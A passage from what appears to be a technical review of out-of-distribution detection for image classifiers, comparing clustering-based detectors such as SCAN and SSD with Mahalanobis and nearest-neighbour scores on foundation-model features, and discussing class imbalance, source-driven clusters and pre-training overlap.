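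The detector did no worse with 10 clusters than with the correct number, 30, even though each cluster then held three classes on average. However, the test was easy, and the same paper elsewhere reports 99.4% for 10 clusters, so the differences are too small to rank the three settings. The test also doesn't show how the detector would handle OOD classes that closely resemble the normal ones.

Using too many clusters also did little harm to SCAN itself. When Van Gansbeke and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 20 clusters instead of 10, accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 86.2%. On the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, doubling the number of clusters raised accuracy from 45.9% to 55.1%. High accuracy is easier to reach with the larger number, because several clusters could match the same class.

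Merging classes can be more harmful under other conditions. In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) merged the ten labels of CIFAR-10 into five groups or two, and detectors trained with these coarser labels were much worse at recognising CIFAR-100 as out-of-distribution. They merged consecutive classes in the dataset's list, whether or not the images looked alike, while SCAN groups similar images. Cohen and colleagues also started from strong pre-trained features, which may preserve differences that the pseudo-labels ignore.

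### SSD and its single cluster

In its general form, SSD, the contrastive detector that Sehwag and colleagues proposed, divides the features of the normal images into m clusters with k-means and computes

s(x) = min over m of (z - μₘ)ᵀ Sₘ⁻¹ (z - μₘ)

where z is the feature vector of x, and μₘ and Sₘ are the mean and covariance matrix of cluster m.

The best number of clusters depended on which of the ResNet's four successive blocks of layers the features came from. More clusters raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 when the features came from any of the first three blocks, but lowered it when they came from the last. Features from the last block gave the best results overall, so Sehwag and colleagues used a single cluster in their main experiments.

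SSD therefore got its 90.6% on this test, reported earlier, by scoring each image with a single Mahalanobis distance to all the normal data. Cohen and colleagues describe SSD as scoring images against k-means clusters, which is true of the general method but not of this result. Their experiment with k-means pseudo-labels is better evidence that k-means works poorly for this purpose.

One possible reason clusters did not help is that contrastive training spreads features evenly, which leaves few gaps between groups for a clustering algorithm to find. *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)* (Yousef, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) explains this even spread, and MSCL was designed to limit the spreading. Dividing the data also leaves fewer images for estimating each covariance matrix. More clusters did improve detection in networks that Sehwag and colleagues trained with class labels, which encourage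 separate groups.

With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, SSD reached only 69.6%. A Mahalanobis detector on features trained with labels scored even lower, at 55.3%, so in this comparison the labels made the features less useful for recognising new classes.

### Results with foundation models

Current detectors often skip both clustering and fine-tuning and take features directly from a foundation model, a network pre-trained on a very large and varied dataset. Barkley and colleagues got the 97.0% mentioned above with a single Mahalanobis distance and the large DINOv3 network, slightly more than the 96.7% that Cohen and colleagues got with pseudo-labels. The two detectors used different networks, so the comparison does not rule out that clustering would help with DINOv3.

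Results have also improved in the harder direction, where CIFAR-100 is normal and CIFAR-10 is OOD. ReSCOPED, a diffusion-based detector by Barkley and colleagues, reached 94.3%, 25 points above SSD, using frozen features from the large DINOv3 network.

Newer networks are not better for every kind of OOD input, however. These are the results of the single Mahalanobis distance on three generations of DINO, all of the base size:

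| Network | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 89.5% | 76.1% |
| DINOv2 | 95.2% | 82.9% |
| DINOv3 | 92.3% | 99.0% |

DINOv3 was much better than DINOv2 at recognising house numbers but slightly worse at recognising new classes. The better choice of network might therefore depend on which kind of OOD input a user expects.

The large number of features may help explain why a single mean and covariance matrix can describe ten or more classes. The differences between the means of K classes lie in at most K - 1 directions. With ten classes and about 1,000 features, the class means differ in at most nine directions and coincide in all the others, and a new class can stand out in any of those others. The two discs have only two features. Their means differ in one, and a new class in the gap between them does not stand out in the other. Barkley and colleagues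 did not test whether this geometric possibility accounts for their results.

Nearest-neighbour scores work well with foundation models too. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests one on DINOv2 features, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as normal data. It reports an average AUROC of 92.2% and an average FPR95 of 28.3%, which means the detector accepted more than a quarter of OOD images. The AUROC ranged from 88.2% on photographs of places to 97.7% on a collection of plants and animals. The score uses no labels, but the features may have benefited from training with labels, since the paper also lists an accuracy of 86.0% at classifying the normal images.

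Recent work still uses clustering. *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture* (2025) clusters foundation-model features with a statistical model that does not fix the number of clusters in advance.

### Unequal and fine-grained classes

CIFAR-10 suits SCAN because its ten classes are equally common. Suppose instead that the normal data has a common class with 950 images and a rare one with 50, and that K = 2. If the classifier separates the classes correctly, the size term of SCAN's loss is

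5 × (0.95 log 0.95 + 0.05 log 0.05) = -0.99

With two clusters of 500 images each, it is 5 × log 0.5 = -3.47. Splitting the common class in two and adding the rare class to one half can therefore lower the classifier's loss, as long as the split separates few neighbouring images. Fine-tuning on the resulting pseudo-labels then trains the network to group the rare class with half of the common class. Cohen and colleagues expect worse results on unbalanced data for this reason, but they did not measure the effect.

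Fine-grained classes are hard to cluster even when they are equally common. SCAN's accuracy fell to 39.9% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and many of its errors were between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. Van Gansbeke and colleagues argue that ImageNet has no single correct grouping, since a person who did not know the official categories would not reproduce them either. But a detector might need to tell similar breeds apart to flag a new one. If the contrastive features don't capture those differences, as in label blindness, the pseudo-labels cannot restore them.

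### Clusters that follow the source

A clustering algorithm groups images by the largest differences in their features, which may come from an image's background or source rather than its class. Suppose the normal data contains two equally common classes, photographed by two cameras. The classes are 4 units apart along one feature and the cameras 10 units apart along another, and every combination is equally common. With two clusters, dividing the images by camera leaves an average squared distance of 2² = 4 from the cluster centres, while dividing them by class leaves 5² = 25. K-means minimises this distance, so it favours the division by camera.

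Fine-tuning on these pseudo-labels trains the network to distinguish the cameras but not to preserve the difference between the classes. The detector may flag images of known classes from a third camera and miss a new class photographed with one of the original two. Four clusters would separate every combination of camera and class, but the user would have to know that there are two of each.

SCAN reduces this risk by learning features before it forms clusters. Van Gansbeke and colleagues point out that methods that do both at once can easily group images by colour or texture, because the network has not yet learned anything more useful. Contrastive training also makes the features less sensitive to whatever differs between the altered copies of an image, such as colour.

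The choice of alterations therefore depends on a human judgement about which differences matter. Cohen and colleagues suggest using this deliberately. If a new colour should count as an anomaly, the user can choose alterations that lead the algorithm to group images by colour, and if it should not, alterations that lead the algorithm to ignore colour. The user doesn't need to provide class labels, but still has to decide what counts as novel.

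### Overlap with the pre-training data

These results are also subject to Liznerski and colleagues' warning that pre-training data may include the kinds of object used as outliers. Cohen and colleagues took some precautions. They did not use ImageNet photographs as OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, and they used CLIP for ImageNet-30 because an ImageNet classifier would have learned from the labels of those 30 classes.

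The precautions were incomplete. For ImageNet-30, the clustering step started from a network trained on all of ImageNet, though without labels. For CIFAR-10, the pre-trained networks had been trained with ImageNet's labels, which cover many of the same kinds of animal and object as CIFAR-100. Barkley and colleagues do not examine how far DINOv3's training images overlap with their test classes. Their results show what a detector can do when the new classes resemble images the network was trained on, but they are weaker evidence about a new disease or an unfamiliar machine fault.

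Pre-training can also fail when the normal data differs too much from the pre-training images. Yousef and colleagues found that detectors using ImageNet features failed badly in one-class tests on SVHN's house numbers, even when adapted to the normal data. Networks they trained from scratch on the normal images did not have this problem.
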